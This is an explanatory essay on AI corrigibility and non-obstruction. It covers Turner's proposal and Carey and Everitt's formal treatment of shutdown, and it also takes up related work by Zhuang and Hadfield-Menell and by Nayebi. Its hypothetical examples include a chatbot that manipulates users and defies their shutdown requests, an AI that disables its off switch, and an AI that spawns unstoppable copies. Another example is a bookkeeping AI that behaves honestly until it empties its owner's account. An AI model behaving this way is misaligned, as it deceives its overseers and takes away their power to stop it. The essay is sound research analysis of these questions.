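Non-obstruction differs from impact alignment only in allowing an AI to leave the person no better or worse off than they would be without it, which is why Turner calls it a weak form of impact alignment. If the person would score 50 without the AI, an AI that leaves them at 50 is non-obstructive but not impact aligned. An AI that lowers the score is impact unaligned, so every AI is either non-obstructive for a given goal or impact unaligned with it.

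The steps overlap, sometimes oddly. In the pancake game, an AI that forces donuts on someone who wants pancakes leaves them with 0, the same as if it were off, and no AI policy could do worse. It is therefore both maximally impact unaligned with their goal and non-obstructive for it. An AI that forces dogs on someone who wants dogs is maximally impact aligned but not impact aligned, because they would have got dogs anyway. This happens because the top and bottom steps compare the AI with other possible AIs, while the middle three compare it with leaving the AI off.

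### An AI that accepts correction and still obstructs

Corrigibility concerns how an AI behaves when people correct it, so it doesn't fall on this scale. Turner thinks that an AI that is satisfactorily corrigible for a set of goals is generally also non-obstructive for that set. He wouldn't call an AI corrigible enough if merely switching it on meant that people had to give up a lot to get what they wanted.

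He allows one exception, an AI that moves too fast for anyone to correct it in time. Suppose a pension fund's trading AI makes bad trades that cost the fund 2 of its 100 points every minute. The AI is corrigible in the literal sense, because it would stop as soon as the trustees told it to and it doesn't try to influence them. But they need half an hour to notice the losses and agree on what to do, so the fund loses 60 points. If the AI traded at a tenth of the speed, it would still be corrigible in this sense, but the fund would lose only 6 points.

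A slow AI can fail too. The AI that hurts one random person each day lets its owners switch it off, but if they do so after the first day, it has already hurt someone who would otherwise have been safe. Turner could answer that this AI isn't satisfactorily corrigible. But if an AI counts as satisfactorily corrigible only when switching it on does people little harm, the claim that satisfactory corrigibility implies non-obstruction is close to true by definition.

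Turner also thinks of corrigibility as relative to a set of goals. He imagines an AI that lets its user correct it if and only if it knows that the user isn't trying to maximise torture. We would probably still call this AI corrigible to us, and we would be fine as long as its beliefs were accurate.

### A non-obstructive AI that nobody can correct

An AI can also be non-obstructive without being corrigible. Turner describes one that hides, compensates people for the small amount of energy it uses, and destroys itself once they have built a friendly AI. People can't correct it because they can't find it, but it leaves them no worse off.

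Turner's second case is an AI that greatly increases what people can do and leaves them to decide their own future, but doesn't let them change the AI itself. If everybody scores 70 with the AI instead of 50 without it, the AI is non-obstructive for all their goals. It is literally incorrigible, but Turner thinks it would be odd to call it that, because the word suggests something hostile. It also need not be intent aligned, since it may not try to find out what anybody wants.

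The result in both cases depends on which goals are in *S*. Someone who wants people to be able to switch off every AI in the world does worse if either of these AIs is running, so neither AI is non-obstructive if *S* includes that goal.

Non-obstruction isn't logically weaker than literal corrigibility, because corrigibility doesn't imply non-obstruction. The trading AI, for example, is corrigible but obstructive. "Weaker" is still a fair description of what non-obstruction requires of an AI's behaviour, since it prescribes no particular behaviour, and an AI that people can correct promptly and well should usually be non-obstructive too. But non-obstruction also requires a result that corrigibility doesn't guarantee. Carey and Everitt later made the relation precise with an equivalence theorem, which holds under certain conditions for their own formal variant of corrigibility.

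### Results and intentions

Turner gives two versions of each property, one about what an AI actually brings about and one about what it tries to do.

| | Alignment | Corrigibility | Non-obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | Actually makes good things happen | (no entry) | Actually doesn't lower attainable utility |
| Intent | Tries to make good things happen | Tries to let people correct it without manipulating them | Tries not to lower attainable utility |

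He leaves one cell without a definition because he regards corrigibility as a property of an AI's policy, not of the state the world ends up in. An AI can be ready to accept correction even if nobody ever tries to correct it. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher then at DeepMind, suggested filling the gap with "empirical corrigibility", meaning that people actually end up able to correct the AI. The trading AI lacks this property because the trustees can't stop it before it has done most of the damage. So the exception for speed is an exception to the literal definition, and Shah's term would largely remove it.

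An AI can have the intent version of non-obstruction without the impact version. Suppose an AI runs a valley's reservoir and tries not to leave farmers, anglers or householders less able to get what they want than before. It relies on an old map that leaves out a new village, so it floods the village. The AI meant no harm, but it has obstructed almost every goal the villagers might have. An AI can also have the impact version without the intent version. Turner's joking example is an AI that privately laments people's failure to welcome their AI overlords while it follows a policy that helps them.

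Intent alignment also differs from intent non-obstruction because an intent-aligned AI tries to serve the goal people actually have. If it is confident that a customer wants blue shoes, it might order a blue pair that the shop won't take back, which lowers the customer's score for every other colour. An AI that was only trying not to obstruct would avoid that purchase in case it was wrong about the colour, but it could also achieve its aim by doing nothing. Turner hopes an intent-aligned AI would want to remain flexible about people's goals, in which case it would wait for the customer to confirm the colour.

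### How trying to be corrigible is supposed to help

According to Turner, each of these properties supports the next. An AI that tries to let people correct it is more likely to be correctable. If people can correct it, it is less likely to obstruct them, whichever of many goals they have. An AI that doesn't obstruct any of those goals protects people who don't know which one is theirs.

Turner expects the middle link to hold because people's goals are private. A woman who can't describe her ideal garden can still see that a hedge is in the wrong place and have the gardening robot move it. He thinks people's own actions are far more likely to suit their goals than an AI policy they design in advance.

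Each link can fail on its own. The robot might be willing to take instructions but have a faulty microphone. It might hear the woman but cut down the hedge before she finishes her sentence. Or it might do no harm by any goal its designers thought of, while she cares about a kind of moth they had never heard of.

An AI that empowers everyone but refuses correction is broadly non-obstructive without being corrigible, which is why Turner regards corrigibility as a proxy for what people want. He applies the same reasoning to design errors, which matter because they keep the AI from serving its intended goals. In his view, the benefits of corrigibility therefore reduce to a kind of alignment with many possible goals.

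### Does the idea depend on one kind of risk?

Shah thought non-obstruction was a useful aim if the danger comes from an AI that maximises the wrong reward. Such an AI produces a spike in the landscape, so looking for designs that avoid spikes makes sense. But he wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that he did not much like this model of the risk, and guessed that he was in the minority. He later told a commenter there that an agent maximising expected utility was not a great model of what AI systems would be like by default.

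When Shah showed him a draft of these remarks, Turner asked why the idea should depend on that model, since his definition concerns only the consequences of an AI's policy. Shah replied that the analysis wasn't wrong under other models, just less useful, because the remedies it suggests, such as limiting an AI's impact, make most sense against a maximiser. Turner said that he didn't usually think of the risk as coming from maximisers either. He worried about a trained policy doing bad things for various reasons, only one of which was a wrongly specified reward.

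Both points seem right. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice because it has misread a dosage table, Turner's test correctly counts the harm. But the landscape won't help its developers find the misreading, and there may be no spike to flatten. Shah instead wants researchers to be able to take a fuzzy but fairly well-specified task and build an AI that reliably does it as they intended, at a level beyond human ability. He grants that this wouldn't let people leave the future in the AI's hands, but he thinks it would address his main worry, an AI that works against them.

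### Motives that carry over to new surroundings

Shah cares a lot about whether a safety property depends on an AI's surroundings. Non-obstruction depends on them because it concerns outcomes. Suppose engineers show that a lawn-mowing robot is non-obstructive in a garden that has only grass. They have to check again before using it in a garden with a pond, where it might shred the water lilies. A robot that tries to find out what its owner wants has a reason to ask about the lilies wherever it is.

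Turner agreed that this was an attraction of intent alignment. He said that if a capable AI is trying to help, we need to know less about its environment to expect good results. Shah agreed but thought the point had little to do with non-obstruction, since he would have accepted it before reading Turner's proposal.

The advantage holds only if the robot keeps the same motive in a new setting. A robot that learned to ask questions in a hundred gardens might stop asking in a car park. People would then have to check its motives in new conditions, which may be harder than checking its effect on the lilies.

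### Keeping options open

Shah arrived at something like non-obstruction differently. Since people can't specify their goals exactly, they might ask for an AI that would be good whatever those goals were. They may not know how to make an AI infer goals well either, so they might ask for one that leaves them in control of which goals anybody pursues later. Non-obstruction is one way to formalise this last request, but Shah preferred "preserve our option value".

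The two can give different results. An AI that asks each person which city they want to live in, moves them there and stops them from leaving can be non-obstructive at activation, even though it has removed the option of living anywhere else. Like the AI that refuses a second food order, it fails only Turner's stricter condition, once somebody would do better by leaving. Shah's phrase makes the reason clearer, because options are valuable to people who may later learn more about what they want. But he didn't give a formula for it, and any formula would have to specify which options count, much as Turner's has to specify which goals count.

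### Better, or merely no worse?

Shah also objected that non-obstruction requires too little. He said that intent alignment gives people an AI that makes their lives better, whereas a non-obstructive AI only has to leave them no worse off. Turner replied that he hadn't meant to equate the two, and that wanting to be flexibly helpful and broadly empowering is a stronger property than non-obstruction. Shah accepted this but raised the same objection about corrigibility, which he thought also offers more than non-obstruction.

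Turner answered that it depends on the meaning of "corrigibility". In Christiano's broad sense, which Turner equates with intent alignment, corrigibility does bring more than non-obstruction. In the literal sense, it brings non-obstruction at best, and not even that if the AI is too fast. Shah agreed about speed, but argued that if the AI is slow enough, people can keep correcting it until it actively helps them, so they usually end up better off.

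For a formal version of this argument, he cited *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, in which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who cares about several features of the world but can tell a robot about only some of them. In one example, the designer of a website that recommends content cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community. Her utility is the sum of the four levels, and limited attention and screen space keep the sum of their squares at or below 100. The best she can do is 5 for each, a total of 20.

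Suppose revenue and engagement start at 3 each, and variety and well-being at about 6.4 each, for a total of about 18.8. (These starting levels are invented, and none of the four can go below 0.) The designer tells the robot to maximise revenue plus engagement. As the robot shifts resources towards those two, the total of all four rises, reaching 20 when each is at 5. The robot keeps shifting resources, and the total falls to about 14.1, with variety and well-being both at 0.

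Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this holds more generally. Suppose that states of the world too far in any direction are either impossible or undesirable, and that at least one omitted feature can fall far enough. Then a robot with a fixed, incomplete goal eventually makes the person worse off. If that feature can fall without limit, so can the person's utility. The result doesn't depend on how the robot optimises.

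The person can then intervene at regular intervals to keep the robot's goal, replace it, or switch the robot off. The robot always complies, so the model assumes that people can correct it. A commenter on the Alignment Newsletter thought the model would be great for studying what happens after people have learned to implement corrigibility.

In this model, correction alone guarantees the designer only non-obstruction, meaning that she does no worse than if she had left the robot off. In the worst case, the robot could destroy a huge amount of variety for a tiny gain in revenue before she could react. To be sure of not losing, she has to switch it off immediately, for a gain of zero. She would also get zero by leaving it off, since the model doesn't allow her to change the world without the robot.

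To guarantee a gain, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add the assumption that the robot is efficient. It may reduce variety to pay for more revenue, but it doesn't waste anything on the way. The person also has to choose the right features to tell it about, which are those with the highest sensitivity:

sensitivity of feature *i* = (∂*U*/∂*s*ᵢ) ÷ (∂*C*/∂*s*ᵢ).

Here *s*ᵢ is the level of the feature, *U* is the person's utility and *C* measures how much of the limited resources the current state uses up. Sensitivity is roughly how much utility the person gains by using slightly more resources on that feature. In the example it equals 1/(2*s*ᵢ), which is about 0.17 for revenue and engagement at the start and about 0.08 for the other two, so the designer was right to name revenue and engagement first. While an efficient robot stays close enough to the starting point, anything it does to advance that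 goal also raises her true utility.

Slowness matters here because the robot's top speed multiplied by the time between interventions must be small enough to keep the robot within the region where the guarantee holds. If the designer checks when all four levels are at 5, she can stop the robot with a total of 20. If she checks after revenue and engagement have passed about 6.4, the total is already lower than when she started.

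The same strategy works for other goals, provided that the person wants more of every feature and each feature has diminishing returns. A designer who cared three times as much about variety would name variety from the start, and she would also gain. People with many different goals could therefore each do better with this robot on than off, even though nobody tells it their complete goal. For those goals, this is a stronger result than non-obstruction, which only requires that people do no worse with the robot on.

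Progress can still stop early. Suppose the designer can name only two features, and three of the four stand at 4 while the last is at about 7.2, for a total of about 19.2. Three features are now tied for most important, so she can't pick two that matter more than the rest, and the guarantee no longer holds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that she can get past this point if the robot can also keep every unnamed feature constant. She names the most and least sensitive features and lets the robot trade one against the other, then repeats this with a new pair. Three trades bring the total to 20, and in general the process converges on the best possible state. They acknowledge that it would be hard to make a robot avoid affecting a large and unknown set of features.

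Shah told Turner that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper proved a gain from correction and slow change. That summary omits the condition that the robot be efficient, without which the guaranteed gain is zero, though the fuller account in the Alignment Newsletter includes it. The person in the model also has to know how much each feature matters at the moment, including those she can't tell the robot about, whereas Turner was worried about people who don't know what they want. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave uncertain preferences and limits on human rationality to future work. One concern in NeurIPS's summary of the paper's peer reviews (*Consequences of Misaligned AI*, 2020) was whether the results apply to real settings.

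Turner found the paper relevant and suggestive. He accepted that corrigibility, slowness and some assumptions about the environment might together imply non-obstruction, and perhaps even a weak kind of impact alignment, but only with a further condition, which he wrote as "???". He thought this condition might depend on how intelligent the human is and on which goals the AI must not obstruct, and he wanted to identify it before relying on the implication in the cases that matter. Shah agreed.

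## What has been proved about non-obstruction and shutdown?

Turner was looking for a condition that, together with corrigibility, would guarantee that an AI doesn't obstruct people. Carey and Everitt found one for the simplest kind of correction, a single request to shut down. The condition is that people ask for a shutdown whenever they would be better off with one. If they do, and the AI obeys, it is non-obstructive for a very wide range of goals.

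### The shutdown problem

Their model has four steps, which they illustrate with the chatbot trained to keep people talking.

1. The AI acts. The chatbot can manipulate the user or leave them alone.
2. The human asks the AI to shut down or lets it continue.
3. The AI acts again. The chatbot can obey the user or not.
4. The AI shuts down or keeps running, which affects the human's utility.

The model separates the AI's second action from the shutdown because an AI may be unable to stop what it has started. A shutdown has to include any other agents the AI has created, so a chatbot that had copied itself to another server couldn't shut down just by closing its own window. The model also covers the case where a human cuts the AI's power, so that the request takes effect whatever the AI decides.

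Carey and Everitt think solving the narrow case of a single yes-or-no request is probably key to the general problem, because an AI that has shut down is unlikely to resist further corrections. One can also divide a long interaction into many such problems, one for each moment at which the AI could shut down, and count everything it did before that moment as its first action.

In the chatbot example, a user is equally likely to enjoy the conversation or dislike it. If the chatbot keeps running, a user who enjoys it gets 1 and a user who dislikes it gets −1. A shutdown gives 0 either way. Without manipulation, users ask for a shutdown exactly when they dislike the conversation. With manipulation, they ask for one exactly when they enjoy it.

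A respectful chatbot manipulates nobody and does what users ask. It keeps running for the half who enjoy it and stops for the rest, so users get 1/2 on average. A manipulative chatbot makes every user ask for the opposite of what they want, then does the opposite of what they ask. The two reversals cancel out, so it keeps running for the same users and the average is again 1/2.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

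Let H = 0 mean that the human asks for a shutdown, and S = 0 that the shutdown happens. U is the human's utility, and U₀ is the utility they would get if the AI shut down at step 4, whatever it was going to do. E stands for expected value. Carey and Everitt define three properties:

- Obedience: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1.
- Vigilance: the human asks for a shutdown whenever E[U | *k*] < E[U₀ | *k*], where *k* is everything the human has observed.
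- Caution: E[U₀] ≥ 0.

The expression do(H = 0) means that we set the human's request to "shut down", whatever the human would have chosen, and see what the AI does. In his doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) reasons that a system is presumably controllable if its overseer's instructions have some causal effect on what it does. Obedience therefore extends to requests that nobody actually makes. If a man loves the chatbot and never asks it to stop, it is still disobedient if it would have ignored him. Carey and Everitt also define a weaker property, obedience "on distribution", which only requires an AI to obey the requests people actually make.

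A vigilant human may still ask for a shutdown more often than necessary. Vigilance is mainly a property of the human, but it also depends on the AI's policy. A policy *ensures* vigilance only if the human is vigilant with probability 1 when the AI follows it. An AI that lies to people about what it is doing may fail this condition.

Caution prevents an AI from avoiding shutdown by making itself indispensable. Zero stands for the minimum utility people choose to accept.

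An AI with all three properties is shutdown instructable, Carey and Everitt's formal variant of corrigibility. They prove that any such AI is beneficial, meaning E[U] ≥ 0. The definition covers three of the four criteria in the 2015 corrigibility paper fairly directly: people can shut the AI down, their request gets through, and any agents it has created stop too. It covers manipulation less fully. The AI can't avoid a shutdown by threatening people, deceiving them or withholding information, but it could still manipulate their mood. It could even manipulate them into being vigilant, as long as it did enough good to make up for it.

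Like Turner's test, the definition concerns what an AI does, not what it intends. It also depends on who is using the AI, so the same chatbot might be shutdown instructable with an alert adult but not with a small child.

### What if the human had wanted something else?

Carey and Everitt's version of non-obstruction pairs each change of goal with a change of behaviour, which here is a new rule for when the human asks for a shutdown. In symbols, the AI passes if, after every such change on a list,

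E[U] ≥ E[U₀].

Carey and Everitt wrote ≥ here, which fits their name for the condition, "weakly outperforming shutdown", but at least one text conversion of the paper shows a strict >. With >, an AI that always shut down would count as obstructive even though it was perfectly obedient, and their main theorem would be false.

The theorem addresses a suggestion by Michael Dennis, who commented on Turner's proposal that corrigibility might be the only way for an AI to be non-obstructive. Carey and Everitt's Theorem 14 partly confirms this:

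A policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive for all changes that preserve vigilance.

A change preserves vigilance if the human is still vigilant wherever they were before. A change can fail this condition because the human pays less attention afterwards. It can also fail because the human, who used to want the AI to keep running, now has a reason to ask for a shutdown but doesn't ask.

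Without this restriction, hardly any AI could pass. Suppose everyone comes to dislike the respectful chatbot, but half let it continue out of habit. Each person in that half loses 1, so the average is −1/2, compared with 0 if everyone shut it down. Only an AI that always shut down could pass after every change of this kind.

### Why obedience and vigilance are enough

Suppose an AI is obedient and ensures vigilance, and consider any change that preserves vigilance. The human is still vigilant, by the definition of such a change. The AI is still obedient, because do(H = 0) overrides the human's new behaviour, and their new utility can't affect a shutdown that comes before it. (The printed calculation for this step ends in "= 0". It should end in "= 1", since an obedient AI shuts down on request with probability 1. The slip doesn't affect the rest of the proof.)

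Now divide up the situations the human might be in, according to what they have observed.

In some situations *k*, a shutdown may be better than what would otherwise happen. A vigilant human will then ask for one, and an obedient AI will comply. The outcome is the same as under a shutdown, so E[U | *k*] = E[U₀ | *k*].

In every other situation, a shutdown is no better than what would otherwise happen, so E[U | *k*] ≥ E[U₀ | *k*].

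The human therefore does at least as well as with a shutdown in every situation. Averaging over the situations gives

E[U] = Σ P(*k*) E[U | *k*] ≥ Σ P(*k*) E[U₀ | *k*] = E[U₀].

The probabilities P(*k*) are the same on both sides because the human makes their observations before the AI shuts down or keeps running. This completes the proof in one direction. If the AI is also cautious, then E[U₀] is at least 0, so E[U] is also at least 0. This gives the earlier result that a shutdown-instructable AI is beneficial.

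On a strict reading, situations of the first kind can't arise. Vigilance compares a shutdown with what will actually happen, which is also a shutdown if the human is going to ask for one and the AI is going to obey. The argument still works, because it requires only that every situation be no worse than a shutdown.

### Why nothing less is enough

To prove the other direction, Carey and Everitt take an AI that lacks one of the two properties and construct a human whom it obstructs.

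Suppose first that the human sometimes fails to ask for a shutdown when one would be better. We change their utility function so that they lose an amount α whenever the AI keeps running in a situation where a shutdown would be better. This doesn't create any new lapses, because a shutdown is still better in the same situations. The AI must keep running in some of these cases, since otherwise a shutdown couldn't be an improvement, so we can make E[U] as low as we like by raising α. The penalty never applies after a shutdown, so E[U₀] stays the same, and E[U] eventually falls below it.

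The proof is easier when the AI is disobedient. Suppose the human asks for shutdown whatever they observe, which makes them always vigilant, and loses α if the AI ignores them. Because the AI sometimes does, a large enough α again brings E[U] below E[U₀]. Carey and Everitt change the human's request only in one situation where the AI might disobey, but the argument is shorter if the human always asks.

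Suppose users who dislike the respectful chatbot forget to ask for a shutdown 1% of the time. With the original utilities, their average utility is still 0.495, which is far better than a shutdown. But if each lapse lowered their utility by α instead of 1, their average would be 0.5 − 0.005α, which is negative once α is above 100. A lapse this rare may not matter for a chatbot, but it could matter a great deal for an AI that can do irreversible damage.

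The theorem is still consistent with Turner's AI that makes everybody better off but accepts no correction. If that AI also refused to shut down, it would obstruct people who cared enough about being able to stop it. But if non-obstruction were required only for a narrower set of goals, that set might not include theirs.

### Shutting down when it should

An AI could also try to work out when people want it to stop, without waiting for them to ask. Carey and Everitt call an AI shutdown aligned if it shuts down in every situation where a shutdown would be better for the human. Such an AI doesn't need constant supervision, and if it is also cautious, it is beneficial. Every shutdown-instructable AI is also shutdown aligned, because the human asks it to shut down when they need to and it obeys.

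The manipulative chatbot is also shutdown aligned. It knows it has reversed the user's request, so it can infer what they really want and do that. Carey and Everitt show that it is still obstructive if the user comes to care only about being obeyed. In the table, such a user gets 1 if the chatbot does what they asked and −1 if it doesn't.

| User | Request after manipulation | Chatbot's response | Original utility | Utility if they want to be obeyed | The same, had it shut down |
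|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoys the conversation | stop | continues | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Dislikes the conversation | continue | stops | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Average | | | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |

The chatbot disobeys everyone, so the average is −1, compared with 0 for a shutdown. The paper gives these figures, although its printed formula sets the user's utility equal to their request, which wouldn't produce them. The respectful chatbot obeys everyone and scores 1.

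The manipulative chatbot can also obstruct users whose preferences haven't changed, so the problem doesn't depend on people valuing obedience for its own sake, which most may not. Suppose perfectly vigilant users see through the manipulation and go back to asking for what they want. The chatbot still does the opposite of what they ask, so it stops for those who enjoy the conversation and continues for those who dislike it. The average falls to −1/2 because the chatbot's good results depended on users responding to the manipulation as expected.

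Shutdown alignment therefore protects people with the values they have, but not with other values they might have had. Carey and Everitt give conditions under which a shutdown-aligned AI must let the human give accurate instructions and then follow the ones a vigilant human would give. The conditions are that the AI is cautious, controls its own shutdown, doesn't shut down every time, and remains uncertain enough about the human's values that a shutdown might be what the human needs. The manipulative chatbot doesn't meet the last condition, because it can deduce exactly what the user wants.

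### Shutting down is different from never starting

Carey and Everitt's baseline is a shutdown after the AI has acted, so any harm from the AI's first action occurs in both outcomes they compare.

Suppose a hospital switches on an AI to run its pharmacy, and the AI relabels every drug with codes only it can read. If the AI shut down, nobody could find the right medicine, and the hospital would score −10. If it kept running, it would waste a lot of money, and the hospital would score −5. The hospital would have scored 0 if nobody had switched it on. The table compares this AI with another that tidies the shelves very well but then makes mistakes with orders and won't stop. All the numbers are invented.

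| | Never switched on | Starts, then shuts down | Starts and keeps running | Turner's test | Carey and Everitt's test | Cautious? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relabels the drugs | 0 | −10 | −5 | fails | passes | no |
| Won't stop after tidying | 0 | 8 | 5 | passes | fails | yes |

The AI that relabels the drugs may be perfectly obedient, and the staff are vigilant even if they never ask it to stop, because stopping would make things worse. The AI is non-obstructive by Carey and Everitt's definition but has left the hospital worse off. This is why shutdown instructability includes caution as well as obedience and vigilance, the two properties in the theorem. The pension fund's trading AI also stops as soon as the trustees ask, so their score is the same as with a shutdown, but it isn't cautious because it lost 60 points before they could react.

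The AI that won't stop after tidying passes Turner's basic test because the hospital is still better off with the AI than without it. It fails his stricter condition, which compares the AI continuing with the AI stopping at each later point. Carey and Everitt's comparison is closer to this stricter condition than to the basic test's comparison between having the AI on and having it off.

Suppose that, for each goal, zero is the utility people would get if nobody ever switched the AI on. If the AI is both cautious and non-obstructive in Carey and Everitt's sense, then E[U] ≥ E[U₀] ≥ 0, so it also passes Turner's test for that goal. This argument covers all of *S* only if the AI is cautious for every goal in *S*, which the theorem doesn't guarantee. An AI that is cautious for someone who mainly wants cheap medicine may not be cautious for someone who wants a pharmacy that people can run by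 themselves.

The baseline also explains how the theorem can cover so many goals. No AI can pass Turner's test if *S* includes the goal that nobody ever switches it on. Carey and Everitt compare outcomes after somebody has already switched the AI on, so a person with this goal scores the same whether the AI keeps running or shuts down.

The result also depends on what "shutting down" involves. Carey and Everitt say that an AI should ideally stop influencing the world and hand control back responsibly, since simply cutting the power to an AI that runs an electricity network could be dangerous. If the pharmacy AI printed readable labels before it stopped, a shutdown might score −1 instead of −10. The staff would have good reason to ask for a shutdown, although they would still be slightly worse off than if they had never switched the AI on.

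### How much does vigilance demand?

The human can be vigilant without knowing everything. If a conversation has a 70% chance of being worth 1 and a 30% chance of being worth −1, the expected utility of continuing is 0.4. Someone who can't tell which kind they are having can let it continue and still be vigilant, even if it turns out badly.

But the probabilities have to be right, and they depend on the AI's actual policy, including what it will do later. Suppose a bookkeeping AI keeps perfect accounts for a year and then empties the company's bank account. During that year, its owner sees nothing that distinguishes it from an honest AI. Even so, she isn't vigilant if she lets it continue, because shutting it down would be better given what it will do. She could guarantee vigilance by always asking it to shut down, but then it would never do her accounts. Carey and Everitt note that people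 who know more about an AI's future behaviour can be vigilant while asking for fewer shutdowns.

The condition is also hard to meet for people who don't know their own goals, whom Turner particularly wanted to protect. For example, a woman might be unable to tell whether she wants a quiet garden or a lively one, and would behave the same way in either case. She lets her gardening AI fill the garden with noisy fountains, which is fine if she wants a lively garden, but if she wants a quiet one, she should have asked it to stop. Changing her goal from lively to quiet therefore doesn't preserve vigilance, and the theorem doesn't apply to her unless she works out what she wants in time to ask the AI to stop.

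This resembles Collman's objection about human mistakes. Turner's definition includes those mistakes in the human policy function, but the theorem excludes any change that would lead people to make a new mistake by letting the AI continue when a shutdown would be better. The result is precise for people who don't make this mistake, but it doesn't show how often real people make it. Carey describes his thesis, which includes this work, as conceptual and theoretical, with no experiments on AI systems.

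Carey and Everitt acknowledge that requiring vigilance with probability 1 is strict, and they expect existing methods to fall short in some cases. They also note that vigilance and caution are hard to build into an AI because both depend on the human's true utility function. They test several algorithms against their definitions and propose one that uses the properties as constraints.

### Can a corrigible AI still do harm?

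Nayebi (2025) proves in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* that corrigibility and net human benefit are logically independent, so an AI can have either without the other. Net benefit here means that the human's expected utility is at least zero.

The proof uses a one-round game in which the AI can disable its off switch and act, shut itself down, or propose an action and wait for the human to reply "on" or "off". Nayebi's corrigible AI always waits, tells the truth and leaves the switch working. Because the game lasts only one round, it leaves out the requirement that any agents the AI creates also be corrigible.

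To show that such an AI can do harm, Nayebi supposes that its action gives the human −2 and a shutdown gives −1. The human always replies "on" and so gets −2, even though the AI has behaved correctly.

Nayebi gives an example of an AI that is helpful but not corrigible. The AI's action gives the human a small positive benefit ε, while shutdown gives 0. The AI says nothing, disables the off switch and acts, so the human gains ε but has no chance to stop it.

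Both examples are consistent with Carey and Everitt's results. In the harmful case, the human isn't vigilant, because they should have replied "off" to get −1 instead of −2. The game also violates caution, because even a shutdown leaves the human below zero. Correcting only one of these problems would still leave the human below zero. A vigilant human would get −1, and a human who always replied "on" would get −2 even if a shutdown gave 0. With both corrections, the human would reply "off" and get 0.

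The helpful AI in the other example is non-obstructive for the human's actual goal, since ε is more than 0. But it is disobedient, so by Theorem 14 it must obstruct someone. One example is a person who values the action itself at ε but loses 1 whenever an AI acts without permission. They would get ε − 1 from the AI's action, compared with 0 from a shutdown. Net benefit is defined for a single goal, so it can't show that the AI would obstruct people with other goals.

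Nayebi also proves that a particular design for a corrigible AI is beneficial if the human is vigilant and the game satisfies caution. The proof relies on Carey and Everitt's result about shutdown-instructable AI, but it assumes the human is vigilant, whereas Carey and Everitt require the AI's policy to ensure this. An honest AI that waits for approval makes vigilance easier, but a tired overseer may still approve every request without reading it.

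## Can an AI be made non-obstructive without knowing the goal?

Nayebi's waiting AI receives only an "on" or "off" signal from the person it serves. In the version of Turner's game where people name a goal on every turn, the AI receives much more information, so its designers don't need to know the goal.

### Naming the goal on every turn

Take the town that can afford a library, a swimming pool or a park. The AI follows one rule, which is to build whatever best serves the goal the council has just named. That rule produces a library for one council and a pool for another. If a council always names its true goal *P*, the AI does exactly what it would have done if its designers had built it for *P* alone. So for every goal that the council can name,

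V(*P*, pol(*P*), on, π) = the highest value any AI policy could give.

The AI can normally choose to stay out of the way, so this value is at least what the council would get with the AI off. The AI is therefore non-obstructive for all of these goals. It can't be non-obstructive for a few others, such as wanting nobody to ever switch on the AI, or wanting no machine to know what one wants.

The construction guarantees non-obstruction in this idealised game, but only under strong assumptions. The AI must be both able and motivated to find the best action for any goal. The person must state a whole payoff function, whereas a real council would ask for "a nice park" and leave thousands of details open. Most importantly, the person must know the goal. Turner's argument for a wide goal set began with people who don't know theirs, and the construction moves that problem from the designers to the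 user without solving it.

Suppose the council would score 50 without the AI, 90 if it names the right goal and 0 if it names the wrong one. The AI then obstructs the council if the chance of naming the wrong goal is above about 44%. Naming a new goal on the next turn helps only if that goal is still achievable after the AI's first action. The AI expects a council that wants a pool to keep asking for one, so it has no reason to spare the old library building if demolishing it saves a week.

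### Four ways to avoid a spike

Turner treats several familiar safety ideas as ways to stop an AI from producing a spike in the landscape.

If an AI accepts correction, people can redirect it when it starts to favour another goal at the expense of theirs. Carey and Everitt prove that an obedient AI overseen by vigilant humans is non-obstructive relative to shutting it down. If the humans aren't vigilant, the AI's acceptance of correction only makes non-obstruction more likely.

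A low-impact AI avoids changing how well people can do at any goal, on the reasoning that this will protect the true goal too, whatever it is. Turner developed a method of this kind with two colleagues, called attainable utility preservation. It picks some auxiliary goals, which need not include the true one, and subtracts a penalty from the AI's reward:

penalty = (1/*k*) × Σ |value of goal *i* if the AI acts − value of goal *i* if it does nothing|.

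The sum runs over the *k* auxiliary goals. Seizing a power station would change how well the AI could achieve most of them, so it would incur a large penalty even if none of them mentioned electricity.

This resembles non-obstruction but doesn't guarantee it. The penalty is an average, so an action that reduces one goal out of fifty from 1 to 0 adds only 0.02 to it. Gains are penalized too, so raising all fifty goals by 0.2 adds ten times as much. The method also measures the agent's own ability to achieve the auxiliary goals, as Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. If a robot locks the only door to a workshop and keeps the key, it can still do everything it could before, but its owner can't get in.

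Mild optimisation means searching less hard for the best plan. Suppose one in 10,000 plans that an ordinary employee might suggest would ruin everything else people want. If an AI picks at random from the best tenth of those plans, its chance of picking a ruinous one is at most one in 1,000, even if all the ruinous plans are in that tenth. A maximiser takes the top plan, which may well be ruinous. The milder AI is likely to be safe for any one decision, but over a thousand independent decisions, its risk of picking at least one ruinous plan could reach 63%. Turner also liked approval-directed agents, which choose the action that a trained model rates highest, because their behaviour doesn't come from repeated improvement towards a reward.

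The last approach is to increase people's power directly, as the AI that hands out money and then shuts itself off does. Turner expected this to go well unless people's choices went against their own interests more often than they served them. Researchers have since tested the approach with real programmers and in simulated worlds containing more than one person, and the results were mixed.

### Paying an AI not to care about shutdown

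Carey and Everitt checked four designs against their definitions of obedience, vigilance and caution. The oldest is utility indifference, which compensates the AI for a shutdown request so that it expects to do equally well whether or not the request comes. The fixed reward of ten cubes for shutting down stopped working when the agent's prospects changed, but this compensation adjusts because it depends on how the AI has acted.

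The AI then has no reason to provoke or prevent a shutdown request. But it makes its early plans as if no request will ever come, so it has no reason to prepare for one either. It might let the off switch rust, or build helper robots that nobody can stop.

Jessica Taylor's causal indifference fixes this. The AI chooses the policy that maximises

E[normal reward | do(no request)] + E[shutdown reward | do(request)].

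The AI plans for both cases and treats which one happens as outside its control, so it has a reason to make sure its helpers can be stopped. It still has no reason to keep people well informed.

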